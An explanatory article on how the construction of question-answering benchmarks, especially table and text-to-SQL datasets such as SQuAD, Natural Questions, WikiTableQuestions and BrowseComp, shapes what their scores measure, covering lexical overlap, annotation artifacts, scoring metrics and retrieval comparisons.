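# How the way question-answering benchmarks are built distorts what they measure

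## What decisions go into building a question-answering benchmark?

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. To score an AI system, researchers put the questions to it, compare its answers with the key and report how many it got right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, points out that these scores influence which changes to a language model count as improvements and where research goes next.

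Benchmark builders also have to decide where the questions come from. Some collect questions that people typed into a search engine. Others pay people to write questions about a page in front of them, or run a program that turns database queries into English sentences. The resulting question-answer pairs look much the same, but they can test quite different abilities. Tables and databases are useful for seeing why, because the evidence is small and regular enough for a reader to check by eye how much of the answer a question gives away.

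### Items and scores

A benchmark item usually has a question, the evidence that settles it and a correct answer, and the form of each can vary. *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of the field by Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), lists full questions, search phrases and sentences with a gap to fill as forms the question can take. The answer may be text copied from the evidence, one of several options, a category such as yes or no, or free text.

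Take this small table as the evidence, with heights in metres:

| Mountain | Country | Height | First ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | Nepal, China | 8,849 | 1953 |
| K2 | Pakistan, China | 8,611 | 1954 |
| Kangchenjunga | Nepal, India | 8,586 | 1955 |

Add the question "when was everest first climbed" and the key "1953", and the item is complete.

The simplest way to score an answer is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is the same as the key and 0 if it is not. The benchmark score is the average over all items. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact match is easy to compute, but it is so strict that it can reject correct answers. A system that answers "29 May 1953" when asked when Everest was first climbed is correct, but it scores 0 if the key is worded differently. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025),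 in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the similar example of "Jan 1" and "01-01". Many teams therefore convert answers to a standard form before matching them, but their rules differ, which makes scores from different teams hard to compare.

A gentler measure, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall *R*, the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

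F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a system answers "29 May 1953" and the reference answer is "1953", *P* is 1/3 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.5. The choice of measure can change a score considerably. In *Open Domain Question Answering over Tables via Dense Retrieval*, Herzig, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested systems on search-engine questions with answers in Wikipedia tables. Their best system scored 37.7 by exact match and 47.7 by F1 on the same answers.

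The score is also subject to sampling error. Their test set had 966 questions, so the margin of error on that 37.7 is about three points either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Tables, databases and SQL

Table question answering means answering questions from tables, sometimes with accompanying text or images. Zhou and colleagues distinguish retrieval questions, which only require finding the right cell, from reasoning questions, which also require a calculation or some other further step. They also distinguish benchmarks that supply the table from those that leave the system to find it in a large collection.

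Finding the right table can be a large part of the difficulty of answering a question. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOCuST, a benchmark built on more than two thousand tables from the Dutch statistics office. It compares the numbers a system returns with the expected numbers, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. On the English questions, OpenAI's GPT 6 scored 0.74 when it was given the right tables and 0.52 when a separate search program had to find them first.

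Many tables live in databases, and the usual language for getting information out of a database is SQL. A request in SQL is a query. Here is one for the mountain table:

```
SELECT Mountain
FROM mountains
WHERE Height > 8500 AND First_ascent < 1955
```

`SELECT Mountain` names the column to return, and `FROM mountains` names the table to look in. `WHERE` introduces the conditions a row must meet. `Height > 8500` keeps rows with a height above 8,500, `First_ascent < 1955` keeps rows with a year before 1955, and `AND` requires both. (`First_ascent` has an underscore because a plain SQL name cannot contain a space.) The database returns Everest and K2. It leaves out Kangchenjunga because its first ascent was in 1955, and the condition requires an earlier year.

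Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. The system receives the question and the database, including its schema (the names and structure of its tables and columns). The query is a logical form, a formal expression of a question's meaning that a computer can run. Logical forms can also be written in other languages, and researchers call the general task of producing them semantic parsing.

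Much of the work is matching a person's words to the schema. *WikiTableQuestions* (Pasupat, 2016) gives the example of a question about the city of an athlete's last first-place finish, for which a system must match "place" to the Position column and "city" to the Venue column. This matching is harder with official statistics. One LOCuST question asks about average enrolment at small Roman Catholic primary schools, and in the correct query "small" becomes the code A041906. A word can also fit more than one column. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "name", which could mean an actor's name or a director's.

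Since two different queries can be equally right, researchers usually run both the system's query and the reference query and compare the outputs, a measure called execution accuracy. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark drawn from private company and university databases, describes the score as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. This measure can count a wrong query as correct. Removing `Height > 8500` from the query above doesn't change the output, because all three mountains are higher than that, so a system that ignored half the request would get full marks.

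The scoring can also be too harsh. When Lageweg and colleagues supplied the right tables, no model got more than 16% of its answers fully right, even under a lenient version of the measure that ignores column names and layout. But in 17% to 53% of the questions, depending on the model and language, the system selected exactly the right data and returned exactly the right numbers, yet still scored 0. Usually the result differed from the expected one only in which columns it included. The 16% therefore greatly understates how often these models find the right figure.

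### What comes first, who writes, and who would ask

Some builders fix the evidence, the answer or a database query first and then write a question to fit, which can be called annotate-then-query. Others collect a question first and then find or mark its answer, which is query-then-annotate. In *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) draw the same contrast. They write SQL → NLQ when the database query comes first and NLQ → SQL when the question, or natural language query (NLQ), comes first. They use a double arrow for Spider, a widely used benchmark whose annotators produced questions and queries together.

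Annotate-then-query is practical because every question is sure to have an answer. Collecting questions first means discarding many of them. For *KaggleDBQA* (2021), twenty annotators wrote 400 questions that they thought someone might want to ask of a database, and SQL experts added the queries afterwards. Only 272 questions reached the evaluation, because the rest were yes/no, percentage or time questions or could not be expressed in SQL. Herzig and colleagues started from Natural Questions, a collection of 320,000 real Google queries, and found about 12,000 with an answer in a table. This filtering also biases the benchmark, because it removes questions that people do ask but that the data or the query language handles badly.

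The wording of the question may then come from a member of the public, a paid annotator, an expert, a template with slots to fill, or a language model, and often from several of these in turn. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) describes how WikiSQL began with random queries and stilted template questions, which people then rephrased. For LOCuST, a program assembled each query at random within set rules, GPT-4.1 drafted a question from it, and four experts accepted, corrected, rewrote or rejected the result. *SANE Schema-aware Natural-language Evaluation of Biological Data* (2026) presents a system that generates both the question and the SQL from the contents of a database. One of its questions, "How many concentration rows correspond to drug 9-ING-41?", is clear, but a biologist would probably not ask for a count of rows.

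Who wrote a question and whether it resembles real use are separate matters. Rogers and colleagues regard the asker's intent as the most fundamental distinction among these datasets. Someone asking an information-seeking question wants an answer they don't know, while someone asking a probing question knows the answer and wants to test a person or a machine. The wording alone does not always show which kind a question is. SQuAD, for example, is a dataset of probing questions about Wikipedia passages, but Rogers and colleagues point to one that a college applicant might have asked in earnest.

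A benchmark can also pair a realistic task with unrealistic questions. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and their example of such a task is writing a correct SQL query for a question about a database. Dörschner and colleagues object that the questions in text-to-SQL benchmarks closely mirror the wording of SQL. Both can be right, because analysts write SQL for a living, but the requests they get from colleagues may look nothing like the benchmark's questions.

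The choices combine quite freely, as these datasets show:

| Dataset | What came first | Who or what worded the question | Whose need lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Tables (Herzig and colleagues) | Question | People using Google Search | Their own |
| KaggleDBQA | Question | Annotators shown column descriptions and sample rows | An imagined user's |
| Spider | Question and SQL together | Annotators | Nobody's |
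| WikiSQL | Random query | Template, then people rephrasing | Nobody's |
| BEAVER (its logged queries) | SQL that real users had run | People working with database administrators | A real user's, reworded later |
| LOCuST | Random query | Language model, then experts | Nobody's |
| SANE | Database contents | Program | Nobody's |

BEAVER is hard to classify. People at an organisation wrote the logged SQL queries because they needed the results, but the English questions were written later by people looking at the SQL, so the needs are real but the wording doesn't come from the people who had them. Almost no questions are both asked out of a real need to know and written to fit a known answer, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need to ask.

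### Three questions about one table

The mountain table makes the differences concrete. Here are three questions it can answer:

- Typed by a user who has not seen the table: "when was everest first climbed"
- Written by someone with the table in view: "What is the First ascent of the Mountain with Height 8,849?"
- Rendered from a query: "Which mountains have a height over 8,500 and a first ascent before 1955?"

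To answer the user, a system must first find the table, unless someone supplies it. It must match the lowercase "everest" to a cell, equate the first time anyone climbed a mountain with its first ascent, and interpret "when" as asking for a year or a date. It can then read the answer, 1953, from one cell.

The question written with the table in view has the same answer, 1953, but a system can answer it without knowing anything about climbing. It can find the row containing 8,849 and read the cell in the column labelled First ascent. The question is also an odd one to ask, because someone who knows Everest's height to the metre generally knows which mountain it is.

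The question rendered from a query is the hardest of the three in the number of operations it requires. A system must compare every height with 8,500 and every year with 1955, keep the rows that meet both conditions, and return a list containing Everest and K2. But the wording gives each operation in turn and uses the table's own column names. Removing the height condition also wouldn't change the answer. A person looking at these three rows would have little reason to include that condition, but a program that picks conditions at random cannot detect the redundancy unless someone writes a check for it.

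### Overlap, artifacts, shortcuts and validity

Lexical overlap is the share of a question's words that also appear in the evidence that answers it. Not counting grammatical words such as "was" and "over", two of the three words in the user's question appear in the table (everest, first). All five words appear there for the question written with the table in view, and five of six for the question rendered from a query, counting "mountains" as a match for "Mountain". However, one of those five is 1955, which is in the row that the question rules out.

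Questions naturally share some words with the tables that answer them, because both use names such as Everest. For real search questions, these shared words are of limited help in finding the right table. In Herzig and colleagues' tests, a standard search method that relies on shared words put the right table among its first ten results for 40% of questions, compared with 81% for their best trained model.

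An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how the dataset was made, not from the task it represents. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term for patterns created by a writing assignment. Crowd workers had to write sentences contradicting a given sentence, and they used negation so often that words like "nobody" and "never" became clues that a sentence was a contradiction. The problem persists, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes artifacts as routine in language benchmarks.

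A shortcut is a way of answering that exploits an artifact and skips the intended skill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions such as real use. If every question in a benchmark contained the full name of the column that holds its answer, a system could score well by looking for column names in the question. This rule would work on "What is the First ascent of the Mountain with Height 8,849?", provided the system had also learned that the wanted column tends to come first. It would fail on "when was everest first climbed", which contains no full column name. A looser rule that accepts any shared word would succeed there by luck, because of the word "first", but would fail on "when did people get to the top of everest".

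Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It depends on the claim being made as well as on the test. Good results on questions like the one about heights over 8,500 may be sound evidence that a system can turn a precise request into SQL, but much weaker evidence that it can help someone who has never seen the table. Of the 445 articles in Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% presented evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

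## What changes when the question writer already knows the answer?

A writer who is looking at the answer tends to put part of it into the question. The best measurements of this effect come from questions about ordinary text, because researchers have built large datasets from passages and from search queries and run the same systems on both.

### How the passage gets into the question

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes a Wikipedia passage that lists the main forms of precipitation as drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail. One crowd worker wrote a question whose answer is graupel: "What is another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail?"

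All the words that carry meaning in that question, apart from "another" and "besides", come from the passage. A system can find the list by matching words and then return the item that the question leaves out, without knowing what precipitation is. The five named forms are a large hint that a curious person would be unlikely to give, since few people know five of the six forms and want only the sixth.

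By contrast, the query "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", which people typed into Google, matches a Wikipedia paragraph that never mentions making or receiving calls. The paragraph says that the setting stops the device's radio transmission and so disables "telephony". The shared words "airplane mode" still help a system somewhat, but it has to connect calls with telephony to answer "no".

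### Starting from passages, queries or quizzes

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD from 536 English Wikipedia articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 that ranked highest on a measure of links between articles. They split the sampled articles into 23,215 paragraphs. Crowd workers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it and highlight each answer in the text. They wrote 107,785 questions in total.

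Rajpurkar and colleagues expected workers to copy the paragraph's wording. They told workers to avoid it and disabled copy and paste in the interface, but this only partly worked. Of the 192 questions they checked by hand, 33.3% required matching a synonym and 9.1% required outside knowledge to link the question's wording to the text, so at least 57.6% required neither.

Matching shared words was not enough to do well on SQuAD. A simple program that took its answer from the sentence with the most words in common with the question had an F1 score of only 20%, against 86.8% for people. A sentence usually contains several possible answers, so a system that finds the right sentence still has to choose among them. Word overlap helps more when a system has to find the passage first.

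For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started with Google queries of eight words or more that several users had entered within a short period. They used grammatical patterns to pick out the queries that looked like questions, then ran each one through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results.

One of about 50 annotators then judged the question before seeing the page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a false assumption or a request for an opinion. If the question passed, the annotator looked on the page for the smallest paragraph, table or list that answered it, then for a short answer within it. The annotators rejected 14% of the questions and found no answer on the page for another 37%. They marked a short answer, or a yes or no, for 36%. SQuAD has almost no questions that lack an answer on the page,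 because its writers asked only what the paragraph in front of them could answer.

TriviaQA is an intermediate case, because its question writers knew the answers but didn't write from the evidence. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then looked for evidence by searching Bing for each question and collecting the Wikipedia pages of people and things the question named. They left the answer out of the Bing search to avoid biasing the results, but then kept only documents that contained the answer.

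TriviaQA's questions differ more from their evidence than SQuAD's do. In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia evidence, Joshi and colleagues found that 41% required matching synonyms, 17% required outside knowledge and 40% required combining several sentences, compared with 13.6% for combining sentences in SQuAD. Different people labelled the two small samples, so the gap in synonyms may not mean much, but labelling and sample size are less likely to explain the threefold difference in the need to combine sentences.

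Quiz questions also contain hints. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Any one of these clues might be enough to find Brigham Young. Someone who wanted to know who founded Salt Lake City would probably ask only that.

### Keyword search against learned search

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) showed in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that these differences could decide which of two search methods looked better. They took only the questions and short answers from five datasets, leaving out the evidence. A system had to find each answer in English Wikipedia, which they split into just over 13 million blocks of text.

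Each system had a retriever to pick promising blocks and a reader to pick an answer from them. Every system's reader had the same design, built on Google's language model BERT, so the comparison was between retrievers.

One retriever was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that needs no training. It scores each block by the question words the block contains, with more points for rarer words. It does not match "logo" with "symbol", even when they mean the same thing.

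The other was a neural network that learned to turn the question *q* and each block *b* into lists of 128 numbers. A block's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers:

score(*q*, *b*) = *q*₁*b*₁ + *q*₂*b*₂ + … + *q*₁₂₈*b*₁₂₈

Lee and colleagues first trained this network to take a sentence from Wikipedia and find the text that surrounded it. In 90% of cases they removed the sentence from that text, so the network could not find the text by looking for an exact copy. For example, it had to match a sentence about outrunning predators to a passage about zebras, although the sentence never mentions zebras. The researchers then trained the whole system on each dataset's questions and answers.

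The table gives the percentage of test questions that each system answered correctly by exact match.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Writer knew the answer | Training questions | BM25 | Learned retriever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google queries | No | 79,168 | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | No | 3,417 | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
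| CuratedTrec | Logs of older search engines and similar sources | No | 1,353 | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Yes | 78,785 | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Workers reading a passage | Yes | 78,713 | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

The learned retriever beat keyword search by roughly 7 to 19 points on the three datasets whose askers didn't know the answer, but lost to it on the other two, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A researcher who had tested only on those two would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether learned retrieval was worthwhile from one who had tested only on search queries.

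BM25 suits questions that repeat the distinctive words of their evidence, and a writer who can see the passage tends to produce such questions. When asked for the publication date of *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, the BM25 system matched the exact title, while the learned system gave the date of a different book in the series. But when asked what the New Orleans Saints' symbol is called, the BM25 system found a passage saying that the Saints had become a symbol for their community, and it answered "SkyDome", the name of a stadium. The learned system found a passage about the team's logo and correctly answered "fleur-de-lis".

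Lee and colleagues compared existing datasets, which also differ in topic, style and size, so their experiment doesn't prove that the writer's knowledge caused the reversal. Nobody gave two groups of writers the same facts and showed the passage to only one group.

The 13-point loss on SQuAD is especially hard to interpret because all of SQuAD's questions come from just 536 articles, and the retriever had not seen questions about the test articles in training. On development questions that Lee and colleagues set aside at random from the training data, BM25 keyword search scored 28.1 and the learned retriever 26.5. BM25's lead of 1.6 points was about the same as its lead on TriviaQA. Much of its larger lead on the SQuAD test therefore probably reflects the narrow choice of articles. Lee and colleagues advised researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate systems of this kind.

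Word matching also helped with real queries. In the first stage of training, Lee and colleagues tried always removing the sentence from its surrounding text. The network then never learned how useful an exact match can be, and its score on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points. Never removing the sentence lowered the score by 6 points, to about the level of BM25.

Retrieval has improved a great deal since 2019, and keyword search no longer beats learned retrievers just because the question writer knew the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on puzzle-like questions whose writers had known the answer but made it hard to find. The first five results from BM25, a keyword method, contained 1.2% of the documents needed as evidence, compared with 14.5% for the best learned retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Keyword search benefits from wording shared between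 the question and the documents, and a writer who knows the answer can keep that overlap small.

### The bias in search queries

Starting from real queries introduces a different bias. Someone then has to find the answers, usually with a search tool, and Lee and colleagues point out that this favours whatever the tool returns. In Natural Questions, annotators never saw a query if Google's top five results for it included no Wikipedia page. If the page Google found didn't contain the answer, the annotator recorded no answer, even if another page had it.

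For their own experiment, Lee and colleagues narrowed the set further to questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 88,000 of the 307,373 training questions. This excluded queries like "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", which take a paragraph to answer. Their result for people seeking information therefore covers only those seeking a name, a date or a number that Google could find on Wikipedia.

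They considered the hints and overlap in SQuAD and TriviaQA "arguably more problematic" than the search tool's bias, but doubted that anyone could collect an unbiased dataset at a practical cost. That ranking makes sense for comparing search methods, because overlap directly rewards one of the methods being tested. The search tool's bias may matter more for judging whether an answer key is complete, and many search queries are also ambiguous.

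### Taking the shared words away

Models have also become less dependent on shared words. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, had crowd workers rewrite questions from a later version of SQuAD so that they shared many words with the passage. The passage answered about half of the 365 questions, and models had to identify which ones. After one round of training, the smaller version of the ELECTRA model was right on 90.8% of the answerable questions but only 53.7% of the others, where the overlap was misleading. The larger version was right on 89.5% and 71.4%. Longer training, which helped a lot on other tasks, made almost no difference here.

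In documents longer than these short passages, shared words can also help a model find the relevant place, and one popular kind of test makes this very easy. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a lot of irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks about it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original version of this test, 90.5% of the question's tokens also appear in the needle.

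Their own benchmark, NoLiMa, lowers this to 6.9%. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, a model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version adds a step by asking about Saxony, the state that Dresden is in.

Modarressi and colleagues wrote 58 such pairs of questions and needles. They made the haystacks by joining random snippets from ten books, after removing sentences that might mislead a model or supply another answer. They placed each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gave 7,540 tests at every length.

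The questions are easy when the text is short. GPT-4o's base score, taken from its best results on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, was 99.3%, but it scored 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% to 42.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.6% to 29.8%. Ten of the twelve models lost more than half their base score.

Modarressi and colleagues tested how much the missing words mattered by restoring some of them. When asked about the opera house by name, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 56.2% on the ordinary one-step questions. Naming it also removes the need to know where the opera house is, but the high scores on short texts suggest that this knowledge was not the main obstacle. When the model was given the original question and four names to choose from, including the right one, its score rose to 93.1%, although some of that gain comes from having only four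 options.

GPT-4o did worse on long texts when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword. The longest text on which it kept at least 85% of its base score shrank from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

All these models are now old. Small open models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores at 32,000 tokens of 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0% for Qwen3-4B, which rise to 29.1% and 8.3% with a method that changes how the model handles positions in the text. The strongest models have become far better at searching long texts in general. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 96.3% on MRCR, another test with hidden needles, at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens. MRCR wasn't designed to remove shared words, so this score can't replace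 one on NoLiMa, but we can't assume that GPT-4o's difficulties in 2025 also apply to GPT-6 Astra.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes NoLiMa's design stricter by extending it to texts of up to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the needle as well as answer. The citation helps distinguish answers that came from the text from lucky guesses.

NoLiMa's question writers knew every answer, yet their questions share almost no words with the evidence, so writers who start from the evidence can avoid overlap. But having so few shared words is artificial too, since people normally name the person or thing they are asking about. NoLiMa is a good test of what a model can do without those clues, but it doesn't show how often users leave them out.

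### Hard questions built backwards

In BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, question writers use their knowledge of the answer to make questions harder. They start from a fact and work backwards to a question that is hard to answer but has a short, easily checked answer. The benchmark has 1,266 questions for agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps.

Using the mountain table, a writer who starts from K2 could ask which mountain on an international border was first climbed a year after a taller one and is still known by a surveyor's label. The question doesn't mention K2, Pakistan or 1954. Many people could guess this answer, but the same method applied to an obscure person or research paper would produce a question with very few useful search terms.

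For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that they could change only the search method. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with a learned retriever, using slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1 went from 14.6% to 35.4% with the same change. It scored 93.5% when it was given the right documents, so almost all of its difficulty was in finding the evidence.

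The learned retriever's lead over BM25 depended on the collection. For a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, adding millions of web documents reduced its lead from 6.9 points to 1.7.

The best models now score close to the maximum on the original BrowseComp. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, a score of about 91% has a margin of error of around 1.6 points either way, so these figures don't show which of the three is best.

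How the agent works can affect the score more than which of these models it uses. In a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents. Small models remain far behind on BrowseComp-Plus, the version with fixed documents. In *CAFE* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model gets 4.4% of the answers exactly right, and 7.7% after special training.

A question written from a known answer can be hard without resembling what people ask. Much of BrowseComp's difficulty comes from leaving out names that a typical user would know and type. Some people search from scattered clues, such as a reader trying to identify a half-remembered book or an investigator tracing a person, and the benchmark may be quite realistic for them. But the writers chose the questions for their difficulty, so the mix of questions doesn't show how common such searches are.

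Writing questions from known answers also excludes problems that real queries bring. Natural Questions' annotators rejected one query in seven as unsuitable and often found that the page had no answer. In BrowseComp, every question is supposed to have a short, definite answer, so an agent can score 91% without ever having to ask what the user meant or report that the evidence isn't there. That score is good evidence that the agent can keep searching until it finds an obscure fact.

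Fixing the document collection can further narrow the selection of questions. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages, which people then checked and added to. They kept only 830 of the 1,266 questions, partly because o3 or the checkers couldn't find enough evidence for some. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on another version, which uses 553 million web documents from a collection made independently of the benchmark but keeps a question only if the collection supports every step of its answer. The questions began with a known answer, and the filtering still favours those whose evidence a search tool can find.

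## How does seeing the table shape the question?

People who write questions while looking at a table can borrow its column names and cell values, much as they can borrow phrases from a passage. Those names and values are the strings a database query needs. The table also supplies context, so writers can forget to mention its topic in the question. Four datasets built between 2015 and 2021 handle these problems in quite different ways.

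### Writing for a table on the screen

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) built WikiTableQuestions from random Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns. They paid crowd workers to write trivia questions about the tables. To get more than simple lookups, they gave the worker one of 36 prompts for each question. One prompt required a question that involved calculation, and another required a question containing the word "first" or a synonym. Other workers then answered the questions from the table. Pasupat and Liang kept the questions on which at least two workers agreed, about 69%, which left 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables.

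Pasupat and Liang classified 200 of the questions by hand and found that only 13.5% were plain lookups. Another 24.5% required finding a row with the highest, lowest, first or last value, and 20.5% required arithmetic or combining sets of rows. This mix reflects the prompts, so it can't be used to estimate how often people want such answers from a table.

The wording also depends on the table in ways that are easy to miss when the table is in view. One example table lists the Summer Olympics, with columns for the year, city, country and number of nations. One question about it is "How many more participants were there in 1900 than in the first year?" The answer is 10, because 24 nations took part in 1900 and 14 in 1896. Someone who hadn't seen the table would probably take "participants" to mean athletes and expect a much larger number. Another question is how many events were in Athens,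 and the answer is 2 because Athens has two rows. Pasupat's example table of one runner's results comes with the question "how many times has this competitor placed 5th or better?", which doesn't name the runner.

Writers who can choose freely focus on some parts of a table more than others. *QTSUMM* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) collected queries that call for a paragraph-long summary of a table. In trial rounds, annotators preferred simple queries and tended to ask about the first few rows. To counter this, Zhao and colleagues highlighted random rows, required each query to involve at least two of them, and doubled the pay for creative or demanding queries. They describe the queries as coming from real-world scenarios, but most of the writers were graduate students who imagined being users while reading the table.

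*FeTaQA* (Nan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) gave its question writers much less choice. It started from ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables, each paired with a sentence about the table and highlighted cells that support the sentence. Annotators had to write a question that the sentence would answer, and could adjust the sentence or the highlighting for a better fit. One table lists the ships that the German submarine U-60 attacked. Its sentence says that U-60 sank three ships totaling 7,561 tons and damaged another of 15,434 tons, and the annotator wrote the question "How destructive is U-60?"

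That question is short and copies no column name, so working backwards from an answer doesn't always produce copied wording. The problem is that the reference answer includes tonnage, which nothing in the question calls for. A reply that named the ships and gave the dates might be just as good, but it would score lower on a measure that compares its wording with the reference sentence. Similarly, "yes" would answer a question about whether the actor Joshua Jackson ever starred in *The Simpsons*, but the reference sentence gives the year, the character and the episode, because someone wrote it before the question.

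Nan and colleagues also favoured sentences supported by cells from several rows, because they wanted answers that combine facts. The median FeTaQA question relies on six highlighted cells, twice as many as in ToTTo. The dataset's answers therefore tend to summarise several cells and to state facts that a Wikipedia editor had already thought worth a sentence.

### Making a question stand alone

A question about "this competitor" can be answered only if the system also receives the table. The benchmark builder has to add the details the question writer left out before using the question to test whether a system can find the table.

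In *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2020) built OTT-QA from HybridQA, a dataset of about 72,000 questions. HybridQA's question writers saw a table and related Wikipedia passages, and had to ask something that needed both. Chen and colleagues removed questions of more than 30 words and tables with little descriptive information, which left about 46,000 questions. Many of these still assumed that the reader could see the table. For example, a question might mention "the players" without saying that they were from the Netherlands, because the table was about Dutch players.

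Crowd workers then reworded the questions so that each had a single answer. At first they could only replace pronouns or insert as few words as possible, using the page title, section title and section text. This often made the questions complicated and unnatural, so Chen and colleagues picked out the worst 25% by hand and had workers make them more concise. The researchers say the finished questions are still less natural than real search queries. They also collected 2,200 new questions on 1,100 tables from outside HybridQA, mainly for testing, so that a system could not benefit from learning which tables the original questions favoured.

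*Open-WikiTable* (2023) describes a similar conversion by machine. Its builders used GPT-J, an early open language model, to insert a description of the table into each question. They accepted the new version only if it kept every column name and value from the old one. The question from the mountain table might become "On the list of highest mountains, what is the First ascent of the Mountain with Height 8,849?" The first phrase helps a system find the table, and the rest still identifies the column and row to read.

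NQ-Tables didn't need this rewording, because the people who typed its queries into Google had no table in view. Herzig and colleagues kept only the queries with an answer in a table, which favours facts that fit in a single cell. In their development set, 14% of the questions called for a list, which their task didn't allow as an answer.

Questions written without seeing the table also match it less closely. Herzig and colleagues examined 100 questions for which their system chose a table containing the answer but extracted the wrong text. In 22 cases, the table lacked necessary context or contained the answer only by accident. In 11, the question was ambiguous, such as one asking for the release date of a film that came out on different dates in different regions. A writer looking at the table would have seen several dates and could have specified a region.

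Chen and colleagues complain that the tables in Natural Questions are nearly always single-row infoboxes, the boxes of facts beside a Wikipedia article. Such tables would make the reading step easy. But 44 of the 100 errors that Herzig and colleagues examined were real mistakes, which usually involved common sense or reasoning over the table, such as finding the maximum in a column. Real queries sometimes need these operations, though probably less often than the prompts for WikiTableQuestions suggest.

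### What the extra words do for search

*Bridging Queries and Tables through Entities in Table Retrieval* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions average about 9 words in NQ-Tables and about 22 in OTT-QA. Some of the difference comes from HybridQA, the source of the questions that OTT-QA reworded, because each of its questions had to connect a table with a passage. The rewording then added words from the titles and text around the correct table, which are usually available to a search program too.

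*TARGET* (Ji, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much page titles help keyword search on OTT-QA. BM25, the keyword formula from the previous section, returned the correct table among its first ten results for 96.7% of questions when the searchable text included the titles, and for 59.2% when it didn't. Ji and colleagues checked the questions by hand and attributed the high score to how closely the questions matched the titles. With titles, BM25 even did slightly better than the best learned retriever, which reached 96.3%. The test used only 789 tables, so it is weak evidence about searching a large collection. When Li and colleagues searched 419,183 tables, BM25 found the correct one for 51.9% of OTT-QA's questions.

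On FeTaQA, BM25 found the correct table for 8.2% of questions, compared with 74.1% for the best learned retriever from the OTT-QA test. Nobody had reworded these questions to stand alone, and the tables had labels like "example-10461" instead of descriptive titles. The U-60 table lists ships, dates and tonnages, so if its page title is missing, a keyword search for "U-60" may have nothing to match.

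In Li and colleagues' results, the ranking of two learned retrievers also reverses. Both start from the language model BERT. SPLADE gives a weight to each word in its vocabulary, so it still works largely by matching terms, while BIBERT condenses the whole question into one list of numbers and the whole table into another. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the retriever ranked the correct table first.

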